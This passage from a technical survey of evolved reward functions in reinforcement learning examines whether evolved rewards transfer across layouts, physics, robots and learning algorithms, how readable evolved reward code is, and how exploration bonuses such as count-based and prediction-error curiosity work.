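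When the final results are equal, independent sampling can still be faster. Its 80 training runs don't depend on each other, so a designer with enough processors can run them all at once and finish in the time of a single run. Five rounds of 16 runs take at least five times as long, because each round has to wait for the results of the previous one.

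## Transfer: does an evolved reward help on other tasks?

A search that trains hundreds or thousands of agents to find one reward is easier to justify if that reward can also train agents for other tasks. A task can differ from the original in at least four ways:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The layout | Food and water are in different corners of a grid |
| The physics | A pole is longer, or gravity is weaker |
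| Simulation to robot | Real motors, sensors and floors replace simulated ones |
| The learner | DQN replaces PPO |

A reward may still work when a task's layout or physics changes, even if a policy does not. A policy determines the agent's movements, and the right movements depend on the layout and physics, whereas a reward only specifies which results are good. For example, keeping the pole upright is the right aim whether the pole is long or short, and a new agent can learn from experience how hard to push. This kind of transfer allowed Elfwing's foraging robot to learn on real hardware with a potential that had evolved in simulation.

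In a fair test of an evolved reward, new agents train from scratch on a changed task that the search never used, because an agent that keeps its old network may succeed through skills it already has. Other new agents should train on the task's own reward alone for comparison, since the changed task may be easier than the original. A hand-written or random shaping term is a useful extra control for checking whether the benefit depended on evolution. Most of the studies below meet only some of these conditions.

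### New layouts

The search in Boxes averaged fitness over six layouts, so its winner had to do well across them. A reward that someone has tried only in easy layouts can fail in harder ones. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for the Hungry-Thirsty grid, then calculated the best policy under each reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners.

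One participant's reward gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 when it was neither. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Suppose it walks from the water to the food, eats until it is thirsty, and walks back to drink, turning back early if it gets thirsty on the way. This routine earns about 0.62 per step if the food is 3 steps from the water, but only about 0.38 if it is 9 steps away. An agent that stays by the water and never eats earns about 0.45. The reward therefore works when the food is 3 steps away, but at 9 steps it leads the agent to stay by the water and go hungry.

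An evolutionary search could select the same reward if all its environments had food close to water, because the agents would eat well in every test. The simplest protection is to include difficult layouts in the fitness average. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests another, which is to treat a reward as evidence of what the designer wants that can be interpreted only in light of the environments the designer had in mind. The method infers the true objective from the reward and those environments, then plans cautiously in new ones. For an evolved reward, the environments used in the search would take the place of the ones the designer had in mind.

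### Changed physics: the CartPole study

Gulčíková tested evolved formulas under changed physics. The study is a master's thesis on one small task, so its evidence is limited, but it retrained every agent from scratch and used random search as a control for evolution.

In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent observes the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves too far from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. The usual reward is 1 per step. Gulčíková describes this reward as sparse, although the agent receives it at every step, because it contains so little information. The agent gets the same reward whether the pole is upright or about to fall.

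Genetic programming evolved a formula to add to this reward, using the four observations, constants and basic arithmetic. Each candidate trained an agent for a shortened run of 100,000 steps. Its fitness was the total episode reward during that run, minus two penalties:

- The range penalty applies when the formula gives values outside 0 to 1 on a sample of states. With values in that range, every extra step still adds to the reward, so the agent gains nothing by letting the pole fall early.
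- The constancy penalty applies when the formula gives almost the same value everywhere. Adding a constant to a reward of 1 per step only rescales it and tells the agent nothing new.

For comparison, Gulčíková generated 75,000 random formulas, scored them in the same way and kept the best. This number was meant to match how many formulas evolution tested, but the match is slightly uncertain because 75,000 corresponds to ten evolutionary runs in the tuning experiments, while the final search used 20. A hand-written formula rewarded the agent for keeping the pole upright and the cart near the centre.

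| Shaping term | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| None | Slow and unsteady | Slow and unsteady |
| Hand-written | Faster and steadier | Fast and stable |
| Best random formula | Fast at first, with occasional later drops | Fast and stable |
| Evolved formula | Fastest, and stable | Fast and stable |

With PPO, the evolved formula brought the agent to full performance within 20,000 steps, about 15 times faster than no shaping. The best random formula also sped up early learning, so evolution's clearest advantage was that the agent did not later forget what it had learned. With DQN, evolution had no visible advantage over random search or the hand-written formula. Gulčíková presents these results as smoothed learning curves, without significance tests.

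The speed-up doesn't count the training steps used in the search. Testing 75,000 formulas for 100,000 steps each takes 7.5 billion steps. If the resulting formula saves about 280,000 steps per agent, it would have to train about 27,000 agents to save as many steps as the search used. For a task as small as CartPole, the search would make sense only as an experiment.

Gulčíková then changed one physical quantity at a time, giving seven variants: a pole half or twice as long, a pole with twice or one-fifth of the mass, a cart with twice the mass, and gravity at half or double strength. New PPO agents trained on each variant with and without an evolved formula, with no further tuning. The shaped agents learned reliably in all seven. With the light pole and with strong gravity, they learned 20 to 30 times faster than the unshaped agents. With the short pole and with weak gravity, the unshaped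 agents never learned the task.

The formula used in this test was θ(θ − 2ω), or θ² − 2θω. The second part is positive when the pole swings towards upright and negative when it swings away. CartPole advances 0.02 seconds per step, so θ² changes by about 0.04θω each step, and

−2θω ≈ Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = −50θ²

The evolved reward is therefore very close to a potential-based shaping term, although the search did not require this. The remaining θ² is a small bonus for leaning, worth at most 0.044 per step. The potential is also not zero when the pole falls, so a fall lowers the total reward for the episode by about 2.2 points. This departs from the theorem but happens to help here. The formula does not include the length of the pole, the masses or the strength of gravity, which makes its success on the variants plausible.

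But the hand-written formula doesn't refer to them either, and Gulčíková did not test it or the random formula on the variants. The experiment shows that this shaping term transfers with PPO, but not whether evolved formulas transfer better than others. It is also odd that the unshaped agents failed with weak gravity, because the pole falls more slowly and the task should be easier. The shaping term may help partly by compensating for fragile learner settings.

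### From simulation to a robot: AutoRL navigation

*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) applied the AutoRL search to a wheeled robot that senses obstacles with a laser scanner. One task was to drive to a nearby goal, and another was to follow a long path marked by waypoints. For the first, the search set the weights of six reward terms, including distance to the goal, clearance from obstacles and turning. The search for each task trained 1,000 agents in a simulated 23 by 18 metre floor plan without moving obstacles. After choosing the reward, AutoRL kept it fixed and searched for the best network size.

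The trained agents then drove through simulations of three real office buildings, 7 to 30 times larger than the training area. They completed 98.7% of the long paths, compared with 88.3% for a hand-tuned agent, and reached 89% of nearby goals, compared with 86.5%. The hand-tuned agent had learned to alternate between driving forwards and backwards, which made its routes longer. Driving backwards was also dangerous because the robot's scanner did not cover the area behind it.

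The policies drove a real Fetch robot about 240 metres in three runs without a collision. In four separate trials, the robot got through a corridor only 0.3 metres wider than itself. The only failures Chiang and colleagues observed involved obstacles below the scanner's view, such as people's feet.

These results are good evidence that a search can find a reward that leads to a robust policy. However, only the finished policy was moved to the new buildings and the robot. Nobody trained a new agent on the same reward in another building, so the experiment does not test whether the reward itself transfers. The gains over the hand-tuned agent also combine the effects of a better reward and a better network.

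### DrEureka: the reward and the simulated physics

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the Eureka system to real robots. It too transferred the finished policy to the robot, but its experiments separate the effect of the reward more clearly. A search in simulation can favour rewards that encourage violent movements, since a simulated motor never breaks. DrEureka therefore adds a request for safe, smooth and stable behaviour to the prompt used to generate the reward.

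DrEureka also automates domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical quantities during training so that the policy can cope with differences between simulation and reality. The system takes the policy from the reward search and changes one quantity at a time to find the range in which the policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses which quantities to vary and by how much, within those ranges. It produces 16 versions of these settings, and DrEureka trains a new policy on each.

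Ma and colleagues tested the policies on a Go1, a small four-legged robot, which had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second.

| Reward | Variation of the physics | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed | Hand-designed | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Eureka | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Hand-designed | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, without the tested ranges | 0.09 | 0.31 |
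| DrEureka | GPT-4, average of 16 versions | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4, best of 16 versions | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The policy from the original Eureka could not walk on the real robot. Adding the safety request produced a reward whose policy walked at 1.21 metres per second, even with no variation in the physics. This comparison supports adding the request, but it covers only one reward of each kind.

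When the physics was varied in the same hand-designed way, DrEureka's reward and the hand-designed reward produced almost the same speed (1.35 and 1.32). The rest of DrEureka's lead therefore comes from how it varied the physics. With poorly chosen variation, the same reward produced jerky policies, many of which triggered the robot's motor protection. So a reward that works in simulation may look useless on a robot because of the other training conditions.

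The best score from any search is somewhat optimistic, so the average is a fairer guide. On a second task, in which a robot hand turned a cube for 20 seconds, DrEureka's best policy turned it 9.4 radians and the hand-designed policy 3.2. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.7 radians but dropped the cube after 16 seconds on average, while the hand-designed policy never dropped it.

Ma and colleagues also used DrEureka to teach the Go1 to balance on a yoga ball, a task with no existing reward. In the laboratory, with a strap to catch it, the robot stayed on for 15 seconds on average. Outdoors it once stayed on for over four minutes. The simulator could not model the soft ball accurately, so the real physics differed greatly from the physics used in training. The policy still worked, but there was no other reward for comparison.

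### Robot tests in 2025 and 2026

Evolved rewards are still seldom used on real robots. *Reward Evolution with Graph-of-Thoughts* (2025), for instance, was tested only in simulation. It proposes building a detailed digital copy of the real surroundings, evolving the reward there, and then moving the finished policy to the robot.

*InterEvolve* (2026) comes closer to transferring the reward itself. It uses a shared controller that can carry out different reward programs, so learning a new skill requires evolving a new program but not changing the controller. The search runs in simulation. A physical Unitree G1 humanoid robot then ran the evolved programs for two tasks, using its own camera to locate a box. This kind of transfer differs from training a new agent because the controller can already move the robot.

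Another approach tests the reward on real movements without training a policy. In *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), people steered a robot by remote control through successful and failed attempts to pick up a cube or lift a pot. A good reward should give the successful attempts a higher average. Rewards written using a causal model of the task ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 96.5% of the time, compared with 53.9% for rewards that a language model wrote without one and 50% for a random ranking. This shows that the rewards can be used to distinguish success from failure on real hardware, but an agent might still collect reward in a way that no person tried.

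A policy can also score well in simulation but behave in ways that would be unacceptable on a robot. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's own reward, yet at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### A different learner

The main objection to reusing an evolved reward is that it may work well only with the learner used in the search. Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted to a learner if another reward does worse with that learner but better across a wider range of learners. Suppose reward A scores 90 with PPO and 10 with DQN, while reward B scores 80 and 70. A search that uses only PPO will pick A, although B is better for general use.

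To see how common this is, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards on Hungry-Thirsty, training ten Q-learning agents on each. They ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent without hunger during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. They also used 107 expert-written rewards to compare four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, DDQN (a variant of DQN) and A2C, which adjusts a policy network directly, as PPO does.

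| Learners compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
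| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

The measure is Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that the two learners rank a pair of rewards in the same order about 53.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even for PPO and A2C, the most similar pair of learners, the figure is only about 62.5%.

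In an extreme case, DDQN agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger, out of a possible million, while A2C agents trained with the same reward averaged only 107. Booth and colleagues had picked this reward because the gap was so large, so luck probably exaggerated it. When they trained 30 new agents with each algorithm, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, and the difference was statistically significant.

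The experts in the design study made similar choices by hand. Booth and colleagues retested the experts' rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. Of the 22 experts in this analysis, 15 had abandoned a reward that did much better with at least one of these algorithms than the reward they submitted. An evolutionary search tries far more rewards than a person does and keeps whichever works best with its own learner, so there is reason to expect that it also discards rewards that would work better with other algorithms.

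### How serious is the overfitting?

Some of the disagreement between learners may be noise. If many of the 5,196 rewards perform about equally well, their ranking will change even when the same learner trains a second batch of agents. The correlation between two such batches would show how high the figures in the table could be. The retests confirm some large differences but don't measure how common they are. All the results come from one small grid world, a limitation Booth and colleagues acknowledge.

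The objection applies to reusing a reward, not to finding one. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to specify the task and once as a setting that helps a particular learner. The two-loop search already does this, since the fitness defines the task and the candidate reward helps the learner. A designer who changes the learner can keep the fitness and run the search again. This works well for someone who needs one trained agent, but it requires a new search for each learner instead of reusing the result of one search many times.

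To evolve a reusable reward, a search can average fitness over several learners, as the search in Boxes did over several layouts. With four learners, a search of 80 candidates needs 320 training runs. The resulting reward may be worse for each learner than one evolved specifically for it.

Booth and colleagues also suggest searching for the reward and the learner's settings together. AutoRL navigation instead chose the reward first and the network afterwards, which can miss a reward that works best with a different network. A joint search, such as the one Elfwing and colleagues ran, avoids that problem but may make the reward even more dependent on its learner.

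Better learners may make the choice of reward less important. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that a stronger learner solves several of its manipulation tasks with almost any reasonable reward. The paper uses a modest PPO setup so that differences between rewards are visible. If a strong learner succeeds with many rewards, an old reward is more likely to work with it, but there is also less reason to evolve a new one.

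### Learning a shaping term from many tasks

A designer who wants a shaping term to work on many tasks can learn it from many tasks from the start. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2021) do this in *Learning Task-Distribution Reward Shaping with Meta-Learning*, using gradients instead of evolution. The tasks, which might be mazes with different walls, must share a state space but may have different actions.

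The method learns a potential Φ in the form of a neural network. For a single task, its target is the optimal value function. Each task has a different optimal value function, however, and one network trained on their average may suit none of them. Zou and colleagues therefore look for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task. If θ now stands for the network's weights and Lᵢ for the error on task i, the method first takes a trial step on each task and then improves the starting point:

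φᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇[average of Lᵢ(φᵢ)]

The gradient in the second line measures how a change in the starting weights affects the error after the trial step. Suppose the network has one weight, θ, and the errors on two tasks are θ² and 4(θ − 1)². Before the trial step, the average error is lowest at θ = 0.8. But with α = 0.1, the step closes 80% of the distance to the best value on the second task and only 20% on the first. The best starting point is therefore 0.2, closer to the best value for the first task, on which the network adapts more slowly. The total error after one step from 0.2 is 0.13, compared with 0.42 from 0.8.

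On a new task, the network can adapt its potential while the agent learns, or the potential can stay fixed while a new agent trains from scratch. The second option is the closest equivalent to reusing an evolved reward. It works even if the new task has different actions, because the potential depends only on the state. Zou and colleagues tested on tasks not used in training and report that fixed potentials did better than random potentials and no shaping. Their full method also beat hand-designed shaping in mazes, and in a platform game it beat Rainbow, a strong version of DQN.

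Unlike evolution, the method does not need a complete training run to score each small change to the potential, because the gradient gives the direction to adjust every weight at once. A fixed potential that is zero at terminal states also keeps the shaping theorem's guarantee on every new task. However, the method needs a differentiable network and an error that gradients can reduce. Evolution can use any fitness score, and can search for formulas, program code and rewards outside the potential form.

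Zou and colleagues train the potential to predict optimal values, while an evolutionary search scores each candidate by how well an agent learns with it. The optimal value function can be a poor potential for a particular learner, as Müller and Kudenko showed with badly chosen starting Q-values. An evolutionary search that averaged fitness over many tasks could detect this failure, but it would have to train new agents on every task for every candidate.

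## Interpretability: can people read an evolved reward?

Researchers who evolve rewards as formulas or code often describe them as interpretable. Hazra and colleagues, for example, say this of REvolve's Python code, and argue that it suits safety-critical uses such as driving better than the neural networks that usually learn rewards from human preferences. The word "interpretable" can mean at least three things:

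- The reward is short.
- The reward is readable, meaning that a person can say what it rewards.
- The reward is predictable, meaning that a person can tell from it how a trained agent will behave.

### How to test each claim

To test whether a reward is short, count its operations after removing those that have no effect, because evolved formulas often contain useless parts.

Testing whether a reward is readable requires human readers. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose asking people which features a reward uses and which of them count for more. For example, if a reward depends on speed and effort, with more weight on speed, the correct list has three items: speed, effort, and speed over effort. A reader who answers "speed and height, mostly speed" has listed speed, height, and speed over height. The two lists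 share one of five distinct items, so the score is 1/5.

To test whether people can tell which behaviour a reward favours, Sanneman and Shah propose asking them to pick the best of several behaviours or to demonstrate the best one. A demonstration's score is its total reward divided by the highest possible total. This score can be too generous. Under one of the walking rewards discussed earlier, a reader who thinks the robot should stand still scores 93%.

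These tests also compare the reader's answer with the best behaviour under the reward, which the learner may never find. A stricter test would have readers write down their predictions before several agents are trained, then compare those predictions with what the agents do.

Sanneman and Shah warn that people may understand every feature and weight in a reward and still be unable to turn them into a plan. The Hungry-Thirsty rewards that Booth and colleagues collected support this. Each was just four numbers and easy to read, but even the designers could not predict the results, and more than half of the rewards failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

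### The PixelCopter program

Sheikh and colleagues print one reward that LISR evolved for PixelCopter, a game in which the player steers a pixel past blocks without touching anything. They compare its 22 operations with the 5,634 parameters of the curiosity module. They claim only that the reward is easier to analyse than a neural network, not that it is interpretable, and say it appears to rely on trigonometric functions of position.

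The operators listed in the paper's appendix are simple enough to check this by hand. Let a be the agent's action. With shorter names, the program is:

```
p = the smaller of tan(cos(distance to next block))
    and cos(distance to ceiling)
L = −|a − p|
M = the largest of several numbers, one of which is 1
R = M/10 if 100/(vertical position) ≤ 0, otherwise a²
z = 1 if L equals R, otherwise 0
reward = the smaller of a/10 and z
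```

L is minus an absolute value, so it is never positive. R is never negative, because M/10 is at least 0.1 and a² cannot be negative. So L and R can be equal only if both are zero, which requires a = 0.

According to the documentation of the PyGame Learning Environment, the game has one action, which accelerates the pixel upwards. The alternative is to do nothing. If 1 stands for "up" and 0 for "do nothing", there are two cases:

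- When a = 1, R is at least 0.1, so z is 0. The reward is the smaller of 0.1 and 0, which is 0.
- When a = 0, a/10 is 0 and z is either 0 or 1. The smaller of the two is again 0.

The reward is therefore zero in every state. This holds as long as no action has a negative number, and the PyGame Learning Environment documentation describes actions as index numbers. If one action were −1, the reward would be −0.1 whenever the agent took it. Even then, the pixel's position would not affect the reward, so all the trigonometry has no effect.

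A new agent could learn nothing from this reward, since every policy earns the same amount. Sheikh and colleagues do not report this tree's fitness. It may have been a bad tree that was in the population at the end, but it could also have had a high fitness if its agent had already learned to fly under an earlier tree.

The printed code may also differ from the tree that LISR evolved. The code uses an absolute-value function that is missing from the appendix, and it nests functions ten deep, although the paper gives a limit of three layers.

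The program's small size made it possible to prove this result on paper for every state, which would be impractical with 5,634 parameters. An easier check, which works for any reward, including a neural network, is to compute the reward on a few thousand stored states and look at the range of values.

### Names and comments

Rewards written by language models have named terms and comments, which make them much easier to follow than LISR's trees. Ma and colleagues say human-written benchmark rewards are often less interpretable than Eureka's. But the learner receives only numbers, and a term may not have the effect its name suggests.

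One problem is that the relative sizes of a reward's terms can change during training. A Eureka reward for a running humanoid adds a velocity term, exp(speed), to a posture term, exp(height of the torso). At the start of training, the posture term supplied 3.26 of a total of 4.31. By the end, it was still about 3.3, but the velocity term had grown to 204. At that speed, running 0.01 metres per second faster adds about 2.1 per step, while lowering the torso from 1.2 metres to 0.5 subtracts only 1.7. So despite the posture term's name, crouching raises the total reward if it makes the robot even slightly faster.

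Terms can also affect each other. One Eureka reward for turning an object with a robot hand has a "distance reward" for each fingertip. This term equals exp(−10 × distance) within 10 centimetres of the object but 1 beyond that, so it is highest for fingers that are far away. The reward multiplies the average of this term by a rotation term, then subtracts a penalty of 0.5 unless all the fingertips are within 10 centimetres.

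| Rotation term | All fingertips 5 cm away | All fingertips more than 10 cm away |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1.65 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Whether the reward favours keeping the fingers near the object therefore depends on how the object is turned. No single term shows this.

Other terms are inactive or measure the wrong thing. The humanoid reward above replaced one whose "track reward" was zero throughout training. Another humanoid reward has a penalty called "feet off ground" that cannot detect a jump. It checks whether entries 54 and 55 in the list of observations are zero, but according to the observation code that Ma and colleagues print, these entries are forces at two joints, and the force sensor readings begin 21 places later.

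GPT-4's explanations of its code can be wrong too. For a task in which two hands throw and catch an object, the hand-written reward was exp(−10d − 0.2θ), where d is the object's distance from its target and θ is its rotation error. GPT-4 said it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance term unchanged. But its new reward, exp(−12.5d − 0.1θ), halved the weight on rotation and increased the weight on distance. The success rate rose from 33% to 64%. Success on this task depends only on distance, so the change was probably a good one.

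Even a sensible-looking reward can lead to surprising behaviour. In one run, a person watched the trained humanoid and gave GPT-4 feedback in plain English. The first reward was for speed, with penalties for effort and falling, and the humanoid learned to squat-jump forward. GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs, and the humanoid waddled with its torso low. After GPT-4 added rewards for height, the humanoid hopped on one foot. Reading the code helped once, when the person noticed that GPT-4 had dropped the penalty for a low torso and asked GPT-4 to restore it.

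### Removing terms and retraining

The most direct way to find out what a term contributes is to remove it, train new agents and compare their fitness with that of agents trained on the complete reward. Retraining is necessary because a trained policy no longer depends on the reward. With five seeds per version, testing a five-term reward this way takes 30 training runs, five for the complete reward and 25 for the versions with one term missing.

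Detecting small effects takes many more runs. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the best score on ShadowHand rose from 9.29 to 10.43 after GPT-4 added a penalty for fast spinning. Like the spin penalty in the first Eureka example, this one almost vanishes at high speeds, so it seems unlikely to have caused the improvement. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.3 between runs for a Eureka reward on this task. With that much variation, a difference of 1.14 would reach two standard errors only after about 33 runs with the penalty and 33 without it.

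Removing one term at a time can also understate the importance of terms that have similar effects. In the pot-lifting reward described earlier, the "efficiency bonus" and another term both depend on the distance from the hands to the handles. Removing both might ruin the reward even if removing either one changes little.

A better test of the humanoid's posture term would be to replace it with a constant 3.3. If the agents did equally well with the constant, the term was acting as a survival bonus and not as a guide to posture.

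### Eureka's correlation with human rewards

Two reward programs can look different and still give nearly the same rewards. To check for this, Ma and colleagues took every step from training runs with Eureka's rewards on the IsaacGym tasks, calculated both Eureka's reward and the human-written one for each step, and measured the Pearson correlation between them. The correlation is 1 if one reward is an increasing linear function of the other, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

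Most correlations between Eureka rewards and human rewards were weak, and they were lower on more complex tasks. Ma and colleagues suggest that human rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, leaving more room for rewards that are different and better. A few Eureka rewards did better than the human reward despite being negatively correlated with it. Ma and colleagues take these cases as evidence that Eureka can find design principles that run counter to human intuition.

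A low correlation does not make a reward hard to read, however. The reward with a correlation of −0.30, for opening a drawer, is one of the clearest that Ma and colleagues print:

1/(1 + 20g) + exp(−20f) + exp(20x)

Here g is the distance from the robot's gripper to the handle, f is the combined distance of its two fingers from the handle, and x is how far the drawer is open, in metres. A person might well have thought of the same three terms. While the drawer is closed, the last term is 1 and the agent can gain only by reaching for the handle. When the drawer is open 0.39 metres, which counts as success, the last term is about 2,400, while the others can add at most 2. A reader can predict that the agent will have a strong incentive to pull and, once the drawer is open, almost none to keep its grip.

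The reward with the misleading fingertip term had a correlation of −0.26, and its rotation term is harder to follow. The simulator stores an orientation as four numbers, and reversing all their signs gives the same orientation. The code multiplies each of the object's numbers by the corresponding number for the target and adds the results. The sum is 1 or −1 when the orientations match, and 0 when they are half a turn apart. According to a comment in the code, the next line keeps the value between 0 and 1, but it doesn't do this for negative sums. The term is 1 when the sum is 1 or 0, and 1.65 when the sum is −1. An object half a turn from the target can therefore earn as much as one that matches it, yet agents trained on this reward scored 1.45 times as high on the human-normalised scale as those trained on the human-written reward. A reader who checked the arithmetic would probably have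 rejected the term as a mistake.

### Tests with people

None of the papers on Eureka, REvolve, LISR or GRACE (described below) reports a test in which people read an evolved reward and answered questions about it. For the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues asked 20 people to compare two humanoids, but the participants watched videos, as did REvolve's judges.

The closest evidence comes from studies that show people an agent's expected reward, split into components such as damage dealt and damage taken. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Only eight people, all of whom had seen the reward components, noticed a flaw in the agent's value estimates. One of them described it as fear of what a future map might contain.

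*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) measured how often people could tell which of two reward components an agent preferred. In both test environments, people who saw the components did better than people who saw only video summaries. But their subjective ratings were no higher, so asking people whether they understand a reward is a poor substitute for testing them.

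These results suggest that reward components contain information people can use. However, the participants saw charts of particular decisions, which are easier to understand than a page of code with exponentials and thresholds.

In one of the two studies in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023), each participant saw several agents, each with a different type of explanation. A similar study of evolved rewards could show each participant one reward as code, another as charts of its terms and a third as a written summary, then ask them to predict what agents trained on those rewards would do.

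### GRACE: reward code from demonstrations

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, evolve reward code for a different purpose. Their search looks for a reward that explains expert demonstrations, without a task description or a measure of success. A language model sees some of the expert's states and writes reward functions in Python. The fitness of a reward r is

average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states

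D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π)

where π is the probability that the policy takes the recorded action. If π is 0.25, a reward of 2 gives D = 0.97 and a reward of −2 gives D = 0.35. Fitness is therefore highest when expert states get high rewards and all other states get low ones. Calculating it requires no training run. For each revision, the language model receives the current code and examples of states that the reward misjudged.

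On robot tasks, GRACE also trains an agent on the best reward and adds the agent's behaviour to the "other" states. It does this ten times. The added behaviour can expose ways of collecting reward that do not appear in the demonstrations.

Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on 20 levels of BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with written instructions. With eight expert demonstrations per level, the rewards perfectly separated expert states from other states on held-out data. Agents trained on a single reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. But perfect separation did not always produce a good agent. On a level where the agent must open the door that matches a key, agents trained on GRACE's reward succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

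One of the printed rewards, for setting a timer on an Android phone, is 220 lines long, but its main rules are simple. The agent gets 0.2 for opening the timer tab, up to 0.7 for typing the right digits in order, and 100 when the time is correct. For a six-hour timer, the reward rises from 0.34 to 0.48, 0.62, 0.76 and finally 100 as the agent types a 6 and four zeros. A careful reader can also see that the reward doesn't require the timer to be running, and that several helper functions are never used. This reward is much longer than the PixelCopter program but far more readable.

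The printed reward for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is only 37 lines long but harder to understand. It refers to its inputs only by number, and one comment wrongly describes a penalty for negative values of feature 0 as a bonus. Altogether, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 and a value of +1 lowers it by 2, so the reward is higher for values near zero. Agents trained on GRACE's Hopper rewards nevertheless scored 2,143 on average, close to the 2,212 of agents trained on the true reward.

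Sapora and colleagues also describe rewards that left out part of the task. On a level with two doors, GRACE's rewards often omitted the order in which the agent had to open them. On a level where the agent must put two balls in particular rooms, some rewards required only that it pick up and drop both. A person who knows the instructions could spot these omissions in the code, and Sapora and colleagues note that adding a suitable negative example easily fixes them.

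In the multi-task BabyAI search, the language model wrote many new functions in the first ten generations, then mostly reused existing ones. This partly reflects the prompts, which ask the model to write reusable functions and to reuse existing ones where possible, though Sapora and colleagues describe it as the natural emergence of a library. They did not test whether the library helps with tasks left out of the search. Shared functions leave people less code to read, but a mistake in one, such as the wrong colour code that GRACE corrected in an early BabyAI reward, can affect every task that uses that function.

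## Exploration: can search discover curiosity?

The exploration problem is that an agent must find a reward before it can learn from it, however clear and sensible the reward is. If an agent has to pick the right one of three actions ten times in a row to reach a goal, acting at random succeeds once in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 attempts on average. The problem continues after the agent finds a small reward, because it must then choose between collecting that reward again and looking for a better one.

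The usual way to encourage exploration is an intrinsic reward for seeing or doing something new. People have designed many such rewards by hand. *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms* (Alet, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) starts from the hypothesis that evolution produced curiosity in animals because exploring early in life leads to higher rewards later. If so, an outer-loop search guided only by fitness might also discover it.

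### Bonuses for novelty and surprise

Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, write the general form as

r = e + β × i

where e is the task's own reward, i is the intrinsic reward, or bonus, and β is its weight. The simplest bonus depends on N(s), the number of times the agent has visited state s:

i(s) = 1/√N(s)

A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a state, for example from 1 on the first visit to 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting works in a small grid, but an agent with a camera rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore estimate a "pseudo-count" from a statistical model of everything the agent has seen. If seeing an image once more greatly raises the probability the model assigns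 to it, the image is still unfamiliar and its pseudo-count is low.

Another kind of bonus rewards prediction error. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use two neural networks. The first, φ₁, has random weights that never change. The second, φ₂, learns to copy the first one's output on the states the agent visits. The bonus is the remaining difference:

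i(s) = |φ₂(s) − φ₁(s)|

The bonus is small in familiar states, on which φ₂ has been trained, and large in new ones. Agents trained with this bonus and no demonstrations beat average human performance on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards.

Surprise is not always worth seeking. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) describes an experiment in which giving a curious agent a television and letting it change the channel drastically slowed its learning. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, describes an older proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber to reward the agent for improving its predictions. Random pictures then earn no reward in the long run, because no agent can get better at predicting them.

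If the weight β is too large, the bonus can also outweigh the task reward, which may be why the curiosity method did so badly in the comparison with LISR. Researchers who use bonuses to train language models have the same concern, and *CDE* (2025) caps the bonus for a surprising answer at a fixed fraction of the answer's ordinary reward.

### A forager without a memory

The second experiment by Singh and colleagues tested whether the best reward would include something like curiosity. The world is a 3×3 grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the far end of one corridor, and the agent can detect it only from the same cell. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the far end of one of the other two. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps.

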